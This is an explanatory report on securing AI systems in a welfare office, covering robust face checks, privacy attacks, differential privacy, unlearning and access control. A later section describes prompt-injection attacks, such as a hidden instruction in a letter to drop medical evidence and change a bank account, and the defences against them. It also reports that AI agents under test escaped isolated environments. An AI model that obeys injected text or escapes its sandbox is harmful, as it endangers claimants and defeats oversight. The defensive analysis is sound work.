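An example with invented figures shows how this could affect people using a liveness check that gives each selfie a score. Genuine selfies average 2, with a standard deviation of 2 because phones and lighting vary. Fakes average −2, with a standard deviation of 1. The test contains equal numbers of both. An attacker can move any score by up to 1, including a genuine one, perhaps to lock the owner out. In each row, the check uses the cut-off that minimises the average error it was trained to reduce.

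| Training and test | Genuine selfies rejected | Fakes accepted | Average error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 12.1% | 4.8% | 8.5% |
| Adversarial training, no attack | 18.9% | 1.3% | 10.1% |
| Ordinary training, under attack | 25.1% | 25.5% | 25.3% |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 35.2% | 10.8% | 23.0% |

Adversarial training reduces the check's average error under attack, but it also makes the check reject more genuine selfies, whether or not anyone is attacking. An operator who looks only at the average error under attack would call the change an improvement and miss these extra rejections. The people rejected are likely to be those with unusual photographs, for instance from an old phone.

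Human rights law is mainly concerned with groups of people, rather than with the categories a model predicts, such as cats and cars. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) examines both. It measures how far each case lies from the model's decision boundary, because an attacker can more easily push a nearby case across. In an invented example, the model classifies everyone correctly, but a small change to the input could reverse the decision for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. A different boundary is just as accurate and exposes 30% of each group. A fairness check that compares only the model's decisions could not distinguish the two boundaries.

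Nanda and colleagues define robustness bias as the difference between the shares of correctly classified cases inside and outside a group that a change of a given size cannot flip. In the example, the shares are 30% for one group and 70% for the other, so the bias is 0.4. With the better boundary, it is zero. Nobody can calculate the exact distance to the boundary for a large neural network, but a successful attack gives an upper limit on it and randomised smoothing gives a lower limit.

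Nanda and colleagues tested several modern networks on two sets of everyday pictures and two sets of faces. In almost every case, some classes or groups were less robust than others. In one example, a small change to a Black woman's photograph altered the model's estimate of her age group, while a change of the same size to a white man's photograph did not. One pair of photographs is weak evidence, and Nanda and colleagues call predicting age from faces a flawed task. The broader finding is still a good reason to test face matchers by group, because thieves could more easily impersonate people in a less robust group.

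### Correcting the differences

Xu and colleagues also proposed a correction that starts with an adversarially trained model and checks each class on 300 separate images. If a class does much worse than average, the procedure gives more weight to that class's ordinary errors and trains the class against larger changes, then checks again. Giving more weight to errors under attack was not enough, because when the team tried it on pictures of deer, the model withstood attacks better but made more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

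| CIFAR-10 model | Average clean accuracy | Worst class, clean | Average robust accuracy | Worst class, robust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| With the correction | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the correction raised robust accuracy for the worst class by 13.2 points and lowered average clean accuracy by 1.5 points. On photographs of house numbers, it raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 26.3% to 36.0% and slightly improved average clean accuracy. These gains are substantial, but an attacker could still fool the corrected CIFAR-10 model on about seven in ten images from its worst class.

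Many later methods adjust similar settings. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes one that changes the strength of the training attack for each class and another that accounts for similarities between classes. A third focuses on whichever class is performing worst. Researchers only partly understand why robustness differs between classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), which proposes calculating the class weights and the model's parameters together, leaves for future work why classes tend to form two clusters, one with high robust accuracy and one with low.

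Most of these corrections try to protect classes of pictures equally, but protecting the classes "genuine" and "fake" equally would not necessarily protect old and young people equally. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) is closer to the office's problem. It combines adversarial training with fairness methods on records of people, including COMPAS, and reports error rates separately for Black and white people.

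### Measuring the worst-off group

An operator should report clean and robust accuracy for each group, and judge a model by its results for the worst-off group as well as by the average. Suppose the welfare office tests its face matcher on 1,000 altered images, 100 of them aimed at the accounts of people over 70. The matcher decides correctly on only 30% of those 100 images, but on 75% of the other 900. Its average robust accuracy is 70.5%, which does not show that older claimants' accounts are so easy to break into.

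When a test covers many small groups, the lowest score is partly due to chance. If the office divided its test into 20 groups of 25 images and the true robust accuracy were 70% in every group, the lowest score would typically be about 53%. The office should choose the groups before testing, collect at least a few hundred images for each, and retest the lowest-scoring group on new images. *GF-Score* (2026) proposes a way to compare certified robustness between classes without retraining the model or running attacks, which could reduce the computing needed for frequent checks.

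The office also has to decide how large a gap it will accept. Xu and colleagues aimed to keep every class within five percentage points of the average, both for errors on unaltered images and for errors that only an attack caused. On the test images, the worst class was still about ten points worse than average on the first measure and nine on the second. If the face matcher's worst-off group remains that far behind after correction, the office could offer people in that group another way to prove their identity, such as a visit to the counter, and require a second check before anyone can change the bank details on their accounts.

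## Keeping personal data inside models confidential

Some attackers want information about claimants and don't aim to change a model's decisions. They send the model chosen inputs and study the outputs for traces of its training records. ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) calls these oracle attacks and includes membership inference and model inversion among them.

### How a model gives away personal data

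Membership inference works because a model usually fits the records it was trained on better than it fits others. If the welfare office's fraud model classifies one claimant with unusually high confidence, her case may have been in the training data. High confidence can also mean that a case is easy to classify, so a strong attack also trains reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the real model resembles.

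Strong membership inference attacks take a lot of computing. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, attacked language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that the attack scores a random training record higher than a random record from elsewhere, so guessing would achieve 0.5.

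An attack that performs poorly on average can still identify some people easily. One that recognised 5% of the training records with certainty and guessed about the rest would have an AUC of only 0.525, but it would expose 510 people among the office's 10,200 past cases.

Model inversion starts from something the attacker already knows about a person and fills in a missing detail, such as a disability.

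Language models can also memorise text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers recovered two entire copyrighted books, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model. The paper does not claim that this model memorises more than its competitors. Famous books probably appear many times in training data, so a claimant's letter would be harder to recover.

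A model can also reproduce text that it never memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a comparison in which models reproduced training text and similar text they had not been trained on at about the same rate, because they were copying from the prompt. If a claimant complains that the summariser has leaked her letter, the office should test the summariser on similar letters written after its training ended.

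People can still be identified after their names are removed from training data. A file might mention a small town, a rare illness and the date of an accident, which someone could match to a name in a local newspaper report. OWASP warns that locations, times and visited websites can identify people in the same way. Replacing names with codes protects people only as long as nobody obtains the table linking codes to names. Membership inference works even without names in the training data, because the attacker already has the person's details.

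### Training on less data

The safest option is not to train on personal data the model doesn't need, because nobody can extract a record from a model that wasn't trained on it. The office could train its fraud model with and without each field and drop the fields that make no real difference. It can probably leave out the medical letters, and may be able to replace home addresses with districts. OWASP suggests keeping some identifiers outside the training set, so that the office can still find a person's record if she asks to have it removed. OWASP also recommends deleting data once it has served its purpose, except where other rules require keeping it, as they may for the office's decision log.

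The office should check how removing each field affects accuracy for small groups as well as on average. Removing the number of adults at an address might barely change overall accuracy but lead the model to misjudge households where several generations live together.

The next step is to remove duplicates, which gives the model fewer chances to memorise a text. This is cheap and usually does little harm to accuracy. The same medical letter may appear in a claim, a renewal and an appeal, sometimes with a different date stamp, so the program has to look for near-copies too. In tables of figures, however, two identical rows may describe two different people, in which case deleting one would distort the data.

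A model can still memorise a text that appears only once in its training data, because training usually passes over the data several times. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. After 15 passes, the model could recall facts that had appeared only once per pass.

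### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a model's output. Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's data. M is the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and S is any set of models that it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, whichever of the two sets contains the person's data:

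Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how far the two probabilities may differ, and a smaller epsilon gives more protection. Delta (δ) allows a small extra difference and is usually far less than one divided by the number of people in the data. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that later processing cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again.

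The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to conclude that a certain claimant was in the training data. If she was, the probability of getting such a model is the attack's true positive rate. If she wasn't, it is the false positive rate. Therefore:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

The table shows the limit for an attacker who wrongly identifies 1% of the people who were not in the data as being in it, when delta is negligible.

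| Epsilon | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

For an epsilon of 8, the formula gives 2,981%, which is not a useful limit because no rate can exceed 100%. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, however, the guarantee would still limit the true positive rate to about 30%.

The fraud model was trained only on data about people the office had investigated. Suppose these are 5% of all claimants, and a neighbour with no other information attacks the model to find out whether a certain claimant was investigated. With an epsilon of 2, a positive result could raise the probability from 5% to at most 28%. With an epsilon of 8, it could reach 99%. Even 28% may be enough to start a rumour, so a low epsilon does not make the model anonymous.

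Private training changes the ordinary procedure in two ways:

1. **Clip each example's gradient.** The gradient is a list of adjustments to the model's parameters that would reduce its error on that example. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit, the program shortens it to the limit. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 12 shrinks to a twelfth of its size, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
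2. **Add noise.** The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and uses the result to update the model.

Clipping limits what any one example can contribute, and the noise makes that contribution hard to detect. Every update uses up some of the total epsilon, so the operator has to track how much has been used and stop training before it runs out. Large batches help because they make the noise small compared with the sum of the gradients. The office's 10,200 cases are therefore a rather small dataset for private training.

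Differential privacy does not prevent people from drawing conclusions from general patterns. If most claimants in one occupation have back injuries, the model can learn this, and somebody could then guess that a particular worker has one, whether or not her record was in the data.

### Why measured leakage can be far below the limit

The formula allows for an attacker who knows every other record in the data, sees each update during training and targets the most exposed person. Someone who can only send inputs to a finished model has far less information. Hayes and colleagues' attack had only modest success even against models without such protection.

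A model trained with differential privacy at an epsilon of 8 may resist every known attack, although its privacy guarantee is very weak. Using such a model can be reasonable, but its operator should present this resistance as a test result. A better attack could change that result, but could not break a guarantee that the operator had calculated and implemented correctly.

Programming mistakes can make a model leak more than its stated epsilon allows. An auditor can look for them by running the procedure many times on two datasets that differ in one record and comparing the outputs. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) reports a test that exposed one faulty procedure with a few thousand samples, where earlier tools needed millions.

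### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google tested the model on about a million passages from the training data, giving it 50 tokens of each and checking whether it continued with the next 50. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the model reproduced none of the continuations, even approximately, while all the earlier Gemma models in the comparison had memorised some text.

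The privacy was expensive. The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with the largest version of GPT-2.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

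Sinha and McKenna (2025) estimate in *VaultGemma*, the model's announcement, that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since Gemma 3 is also a newer design. Ramesh and colleagues also compared VaultGemma with Gemma 2, which was trained on the same mixture of data but has about twice as many parameters. They asked the models to write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and used another model to check each claim. It rated 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims correct, against 50.3% of Gemma 2's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it predates the published articles on those topics and cannot have learned from them.

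VaultGemma thus made false statements about things it had not learned, instead of leaving them out. A summariser takes its facts from the file it is given, so these results do not show how often a summariser would misstate a claimant's illness. The office would have to test for such errors before using a private model for summaries.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one unit of protected data. For VaultGemma, the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, about 750 words. Google split longer documents into several sequences and used some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. In general, the epsilons add up, so the guarantee for a text that appears in seven sequences could be as weak as an epsilon of 14. Sinha and McKenna recommend making each user the unit when it is clear whose data are whose. The office knows which data belong to each claimant, so it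 should insist that the unit be a claimant, including all her claims and letters.

A cheaper approach is to take an ordinary language model and use differential privacy only when adapting it to the office's files. This protects claimants, but not the people whose data were in the original training text. A supplier that calls such a model "private" should have to say which data the guarantee covers.

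VaultGemma does not seem to have a larger successor yet. Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example of a privately trained model in September 2026, and other work that year focused on adapting existing models. *DP-SelFT* (2026), for instance, proposes choosing which layers to update so that noise does less damage. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies private training to a model that completes programmers' code.

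### Privacy at the expense of small groups

Differential privacy can conflict with equal treatment because it often reduces accuracy mainly for people who are rare in the data. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) showed this with images of handwritten digits. The training data included only 500 examples of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. A model trained without differential privacy recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. A model trained with it, at an epsilon of 6.23, recognised 98% of the 2s but only 77% of the 8s.

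The two steps of private training, clipping and adding noise, together caused this gap in accuracy. A batch of 256 pictures contained only two or three 8s, and the model needed large adjustments to learn from them. Clipping shortened these adjustments, and the noise then obscured much of what remained. With just one of the two steps, accuracy on the 8s fell only to 93%. Longer training did not close the gap.

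Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern when models classified gender in photographs, where darker-skinned people were the minority, and the mood of tweets in African-American English. In a test on wildlife photographs, the private model did well on reptiles even though they were fairly rare, so rarity was not the only factor.

Some common remedies for small groups weaken the privacy guarantee. Repeating the minority's records or giving them more weight lets one person influence the model more than the privacy calculation assumes. Larger batches narrowed the gap in the digit experiment but also raised epsilon.

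Later methods change how gradients are clipped. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposes adjusting the clipping for each group, which requires the developer to know who belongs to which group. DPSGD-Global-Adapt, which does not need this information, shrinks nearly all gradients by the same factor, so that unusual records keep more of their relative influence.

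*Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) describes measuring the problem by subtracting the private model's accuracy from the ordinary model's for each group and comparing the losses. In the digit experiment, accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on 8s and by one point on 2s, a gap of 19. Before adopting private training, the office could make the same comparison for foreign-born claimants and the small community described earlier.

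Leaving out differential privacy can also disadvantage under-represented groups, because membership inference affects them more, according to research cited by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov. If private training makes the fraud model much less accurate for a small community, the office should first try a model that uses fewer fields. It shouldn't accept wrongful investigations of that community's members in exchange for protecting their privacy.

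### Limiting what outputs reveal

An operator can also make outputs less informative, which requires no retraining and does not change the model's decisions. ENISA lists overly detailed outputs among the weaknesses behind oracle attacks. At login, the office's face matcher needs to return only "accepted" or "try again", without a similarity score to four decimal places. The fraud model can show investigators which claims it selected and record the exact scores only in the log.

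This makes attacks slower and less precise, but it does not set a limit on what an attacker can learn. Many yes-or-no answers together may still reveal a good deal. Anyone who steals the model can calculate the scores directly, so the office must also restrict access to the model file. For the summariser, a filter could block passages that match another claimant's file. The filter would have to recognise near-copies, because changing one word defeats a search for exact matches.

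The explanation letters can still name the factors that led to an investigation, as long as they leave out the score. The score would help someone test whether other people's records were in the training data.

### Deletion requests

A claimant may have a legal right to have her data erased, for instance under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Deleting her file does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove that influence. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) gives the strict definition, which requires the procedure to produce each possible model with the same probability as training from scratch without the deleted record.

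Retraining from scratch meets this definition and is practical for a small fraud model. If the office uses the 51 voting models described earlier, it may have to retrain only the one that learned from the claimant's record. However, Cianfarani and Cohen note that SISA, a well-known unlearning method, loses its guarantee when people see how the model has changed before deciding whether to request deletion. The office could avoid relying on such a guarantee by retraining all 51 models at regular intervals.

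Deletion can also affect the people whose records remain. Cianfarani and Cohen cite an experiment in which researchers removed the records most vulnerable to membership inference, and other records then became more vulnerable. The office should therefore repeat its privacy tests after deletions. It should also repeat its accuracy tests for each group, because many deletion requests from one small community could leave the model with too little data about that community.

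Retraining a large language model for every deletion request would be far too expensive, so researchers have developed approximate methods that adjust the finished model. Cianfarani and Cohen consider unlearning methods not yet ready for large-scale use. Ribero's tests in June 2026 support this view, since none of the approximate methods met the strict definition of unlearning. But that test was too severe, because it also rejected models that had been safely retrained with different batch sizes.

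Ribero then tested whether each model was closer to a safely retrained one or to the original. The only method that passed trains the model on random labels for the records it should forget. Further training on other data, pruning (removing parts of the model) and Selective Synaptic Dampening all failed. Ribero used simplified versions of the methods, so the results do not show which would work best in practice. Nachez writes in *Machine unlearning* that the test has not yet been validated on large language models.

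A model can appear to have forgotten data that it still retains. *Position* (2026), a paper on the loose use of the word "unlearning", notes that a model may only be declining to answer questions about the deleted data. *SMI* (2026) warns that auditors may wrongly conclude the data are gone when a membership inference attack fails only because it is weak. The test proposed in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, 2026) can disprove a claim of unlearning but cannot prove one.

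*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) argues that a person who requests deletion is entitled to evidence that her own data no longer affect the model. It finds that none of the existing methods it compares meets all four of its criteria. For now, an operator should not tell her that approximate unlearning has erased her data from a language model.

The welfare office can keep a more limited promise. It can delete her file and the training copies, retrain the fraud model by a stated date, and block the summariser from repeating her details in the meantime. If it has adapted the summariser to its own case files, it can go back to the supplier's original model and repeat the adaptation without her file. If her data were in the supplier's original training text, the office has to pass the request on to the supplier and tell her that it cannot confirm the data have been removed.

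## Limiting who and what can reach the system

Access control governs who may read, change or use each part of a system. Without it, trimming a model's outputs and training it carefully do little good, because an intruder could open the model file itself or someone could edit the settings after training. Access control has to cover programs as well as people, because a language model connected to the payment system can do as much damage as a dishonest clerk.

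At least seven things in the welfare office need it:

| Part of the system | What someone with access could do | Rights at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Read medical letters, falsify past outcomes | Privacy, equal treatment |
| Model weights (the parameters) | Learn what the model looks for, swap in another model | Privacy, equal treatment |
| System instructions (the standing text that tells the summariser how to work) | Tell it to leave out a type of evidence | Fair hearing |
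| Decision thresholds | Silence an alert, admit impostors | Equal treatment, access to benefits |
| Logs | Delete the traces of a wrongful decision | Effective appeal |
| Tools | Open files, change bank details, stop payments | Privacy, access to benefits |
| Human override | Prevent officials from reversing a decision | Human review |

SecurityWeek points out that criminals could use a fraud model's stolen weights to learn how it detects fraud, and that an intruder may also alter weights without stealing them.

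### Changing a threshold

Someone can remove a protection without changing the model. In the earlier example of the tampered fraud model, the fairness check raised an alert because the ratio of selection rates, 0.62, was below the threshold of 0.8. If someone lowers that threshold to 0.6 in the settings, the check no longer raises an alert. The model file is unchanged, so its hash and signature still match, and accuracy tests give the same results.

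A changed threshold can look like an improvement. The invented liveness check in the section on manipulated inputs had a cut-off of about −0.34, which rejected 12.1% of genuine selfies and accepted 4.8% of fakes. Lowering the cut-off to −1.5 would accept 30.9% of fakes but reduce wrongful rejections to 4.0%, so the office would receive fewer complaints.

The office should therefore sign and date its thresholds, as it does its models. It can also test them every night, for instance by giving the fairness check made-up figures with a ratio of 0.7 and confirming that an alert arrives.

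### From identity to hardware

Every access rule depends on knowing who is making the request. Each member of staff needs a personal account and a hardware security key, a small device that signs a fresh challenge from the login page, so that a thief can't get in with only a password. Each program also needs its own account. If the summariser and the fraud model share one, investigators can't tell from the log which of them opened a file.

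Least privilege means giving each user, program or agent only the access its task requires. Suppose an agency receives 40,000 claims a year, and each of its 100 officials has 200 open cases. One stolen account exposes all 40,000 claims if every account can open every file, but only 200 if each account is limited to its own open cases. Access should end automatically when a case closes, because otherwise permissions accumulate as people change jobs.

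Some changes are too dangerous for one person to make alone. For example, an engineer who wants to lower a fairness threshold would enter the new value and a reason, and the system would apply it only after an equality officer approved it from her own account. An administrator could get around this by creating a second user and approving his own request, so creating an account with approval rights must also require two people.

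Weakening a protection should require two people's approval, but using one should not. If an office requires two signatures to restart a wrongly stopped payment, a claimant may miss her rent because one of the officials is on holiday. The office could instead require two officials to stop a payment and let either of them restore it.

Rate limits cap how often an account can query a model, which slows down membership inference and other attacks that need many answers. At 50 scores a day, one account would take 200 days to collect 10,000. Someone with 20 stolen accounts would need ten days, so the office should also monitor the total number of queries across all accounts. Limiting queries by internet address would be a mistake, because it could lock out claimants who log in from the same advice centre.

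Separate networks limit how far an intruder can go. The machine that trains the fraud model doesn't need to connect to the public portal, and the summariser doesn't need to reach the internet. If the summariser has no internet access, it can't carry out an injected instruction to send a file to an outsider. In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems from environments their developers had meant to isolate, so an operator has to verify isolation. The office could place a harmless test program inside each restricted network, have it try to contact an outside server, and repeat the test after every configuration change.

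Encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt a model to run it, and an administrator of that computer may be able to copy the model from memory. Confidential computing removes much of this risk by keeping the memory encrypted so that only the processor can read it. It usually includes attestation, in which the hardware signs a hash of the software it has loaded. A separate server releases the decryption key only if that hash matches an approved version. Like signed software, approved software may still contain a mistake or an unfair threshold.

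### RAND's five security levels

How strong these barriers need to be depends on who is trying to get past them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the non-profit research organisation RAND, groups attackers by their resources and sets a security level for each group, listing the minimum measures needed to resist it. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for the report.

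| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, least privilege, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, software that makes weights hard to copy, limits on queries |
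| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, confidential computing, limits on output built into hardware |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, supervised access for everyone |

In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible with the technology of the time. Its experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought level 3 would be enough against everyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. The upper levels therefore rest on informed opinion, and nobody had tested them in full.

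AI developers have since adopted parts of this approach. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. Two people must authorise access to the weights. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, a control it called preliminary.

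A limit on outgoing data works because the weights of the largest models are enormous. At 10 megabits per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than nine days to transfer, which gives a security team time to notice. The welfare office's fraud model might take up five megabytes and could be transferred in four seconds, so the office has to stop people from reaching the file.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses graded security. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, reports that Google raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The analysis is positive about this change but finds that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement, with little outside accountability. According to iTnews, an earlier version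 of the framework set level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI.

Among governments, the European Union has made some progress towards common expectations. In July 2025 the European Commission released the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, with a chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards that chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models.

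RAND's scale covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, not tampering. A company could meet level 4 and still let a single engineer change a decision threshold. RAND later extended the scale to the know-how behind AI models, which is harder to contain because it is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. That extension also deals with secrecy rather than tampering.

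The welfare office can borrow the method and apply it to integrity. The basics of levels 1 and 2 make sense everywhere. But level 2 does not cover insiders, and several of the office's most likely attackers work there, such as the prejudiced investigator or an official who sells data. For thresholds, logs and payment tools, the office therefore also needs level 3 measures such as approval by several people.

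### Agents that read untrusted text

An AI agent needs tighter limits than an official doing the same job, because anyone who can send it a letter may be able to give it orders. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Developers can mark where outside material begins, train the model to ignore instructions in that material, or filter the material before the model receives it. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such defences, filters and markings act on the surface form of the text.

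In a benefits office, the wording of a sentence is not a reliable sign of its purpose. "Please disregard my previous letter" looks like an instruction to the model, but a claimant who has found a mistake in her own letter might write the same thing. A filter that removes such sentences would delete her correction, but letting them through would allow an attacker to use the same words. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes NotInject, a collection of harmless texts used to measure how often a detector wrongly reacts to suspicious words.

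Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe while both the agent and its defences depend on current language models. Their alternative is to assume that an injection may succeed in fooling the model, and to design the system so that text from outside cannot trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs:

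| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through documents, because the model reads none |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change what goes into an action, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no; another step combines the answers | Falsify the answer about its own document |
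| Dual model | A model with tools never reads outside text; a quarantined model reads it and has no tools | Falsify what the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a program in advance, and the program calls tools and quarantined models | Falsify the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion, such as a search |

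The first design is the safest and the least flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining several designs, since none works for every task and against every attacker.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, follows the "code, then execute" design. A trusted model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any outside documents. Ordinary software runs the program and calls a quarantined model whenever the program needs information from a document. The software also labels each value with its origin and checks the labels against security policies before running a tool. One policy might forbid payments to any account number that came from a letter.

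### One letter in the welfare office

Suppose a claimant's former husband sends the office a letter about her claim. Hidden text in the letter tells the model to leave out her medical evidence and change the account that receives her benefit. A design of this kind would handle it as follows:

1. An official asks for a summary of the 12 documents in the claimant's file, saved there as a draft note.
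2. The planning model sees only this request and a list of tools. It writes a program that opens each document, obtains a summary and saves the results.
3. A fresh copy of the quarantined model reads each document separately. It returns a date, a document type from a fixed list and a summary of at most 100 words.
4. The software labels these answers as coming from an outside document. The policy allows such text in this claimant's draft note and nowhere else.
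5. A simple counting program confirms that the note has 12 entries. The official sees each entry beside a link to the original.

If the software and the policies are correct, the letter cannot change the bank account, open another claimant's file or send anything out of the office. It also cannot affect the summary of the doctor's letter, because a different copy of the model wrote that summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same effect in software that screens job applications, where a manipulative résumé can improve its own score but can't lower anyone else's.

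Even with this design, the summary of the husband's letter could be false, because the hidden text could make the model report that the letter contains proof that the claimant has gone back to work. The office also cannot safely ask another model to merge the 12 entries into one paragraph, because that model would read any instructions that had survived in them and could still drop the medical evidence. The official therefore has to read 12 separate entries, and also needs to read the originals before stopping a payment.

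### Testing the guarantee and counting the cost

CaMeL's protection depends on how it is implemented and configured. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), an outside study, tested seven defences, including CaMeL, against attacks that plant false data instead of commands. In CaMeL's normal mode, 23.1% of these attacks succeeded. The software had failed to carry the labels over when the quarantined model extracted values from a tool's response, so untrusted data got past the policies. None of the attacks succeeded in strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence.

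The design was sound in principle, but its first guarantee did not hold in the software as written. Even the strict mode depends on complete policies, which, according to the same study, will probably be much harder to write for real workplaces than for a test. The welfare office could forget, for example, that a draft note triggers an automatic email. Before relying on the labels, the office should list every place a value can go.

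Security figures mean little without task completion rates, because an agent that refuses all work is perfectly secure. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes AgentDojo, a common benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, which measures how many tasks an agent completes with no attack, how many it completes during an attack and how many attacks succeed. Defences that let agents complete many tasks under attack often let more attacks succeed as well. In the outside test that included CaMeL, agents using a defence based on randomisation completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks, but the defence only reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 49.1% to 28.7%.

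The loss of usefulness also depends on the job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little, since the contents of an email should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. An agent that searches databases loses more, because it can no longer use the results to decide whether to search again. The office should run its own trial with and without the design. If the agent completed 180 of 200 tasks without it and 160 with it, officials would have to do 20 more by hand. They should check whose files those are, because a rigid format may fail mostly on handwritten letters or letters in another language.

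Policies can be less strict where the danger is small. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes methods that let an agent work with untrusted data and block only specific dangerous destinations. For the office, those destinations would include bank details, outside email and the payment system.

Asking an official to confirm each action is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that an attacker can make a harmful action look innocent. An official who confirms 60 harmless actions a day will probably confirm the next one even if it is harmful. The office should require confirmation only for a few serious steps, such as changing bank details, and show the official where each value came from.

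### Access for auditors and claimants

All these barriers can also keep out people who have good reason to inspect the system. An outside auditor who can only submit test claims to the fraud model sees which ones it selects, but not the training data, the fairness threshold or the record of who changed it. She could therefore miss the change from 0.8 to 0.6.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, which lets an auditor submit inputs and see outputs, from white-box access to the weights and internal calculations. Their third category, "outside-the-box" access, covers everything around the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. They argue that auditors with only black-box access can show that a failure such as a backdoor exists but can rarely rule one out,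 because nobody can try every input. These auditors also cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it, and the operator may adjust the model to pass tests the operator knows about.

White-box access allows stronger attacks and provides other kinds of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter users by adopting their politics. An auditor could not rule this out by comparing its answers to conservatives and liberals, however many they compared. Finding that nothing in the model's internal calculations distinguished the two groups would be much better evidence against it. However, tools for reading those calculations are still imperfect, and nobody can yet fully analyse a large model.

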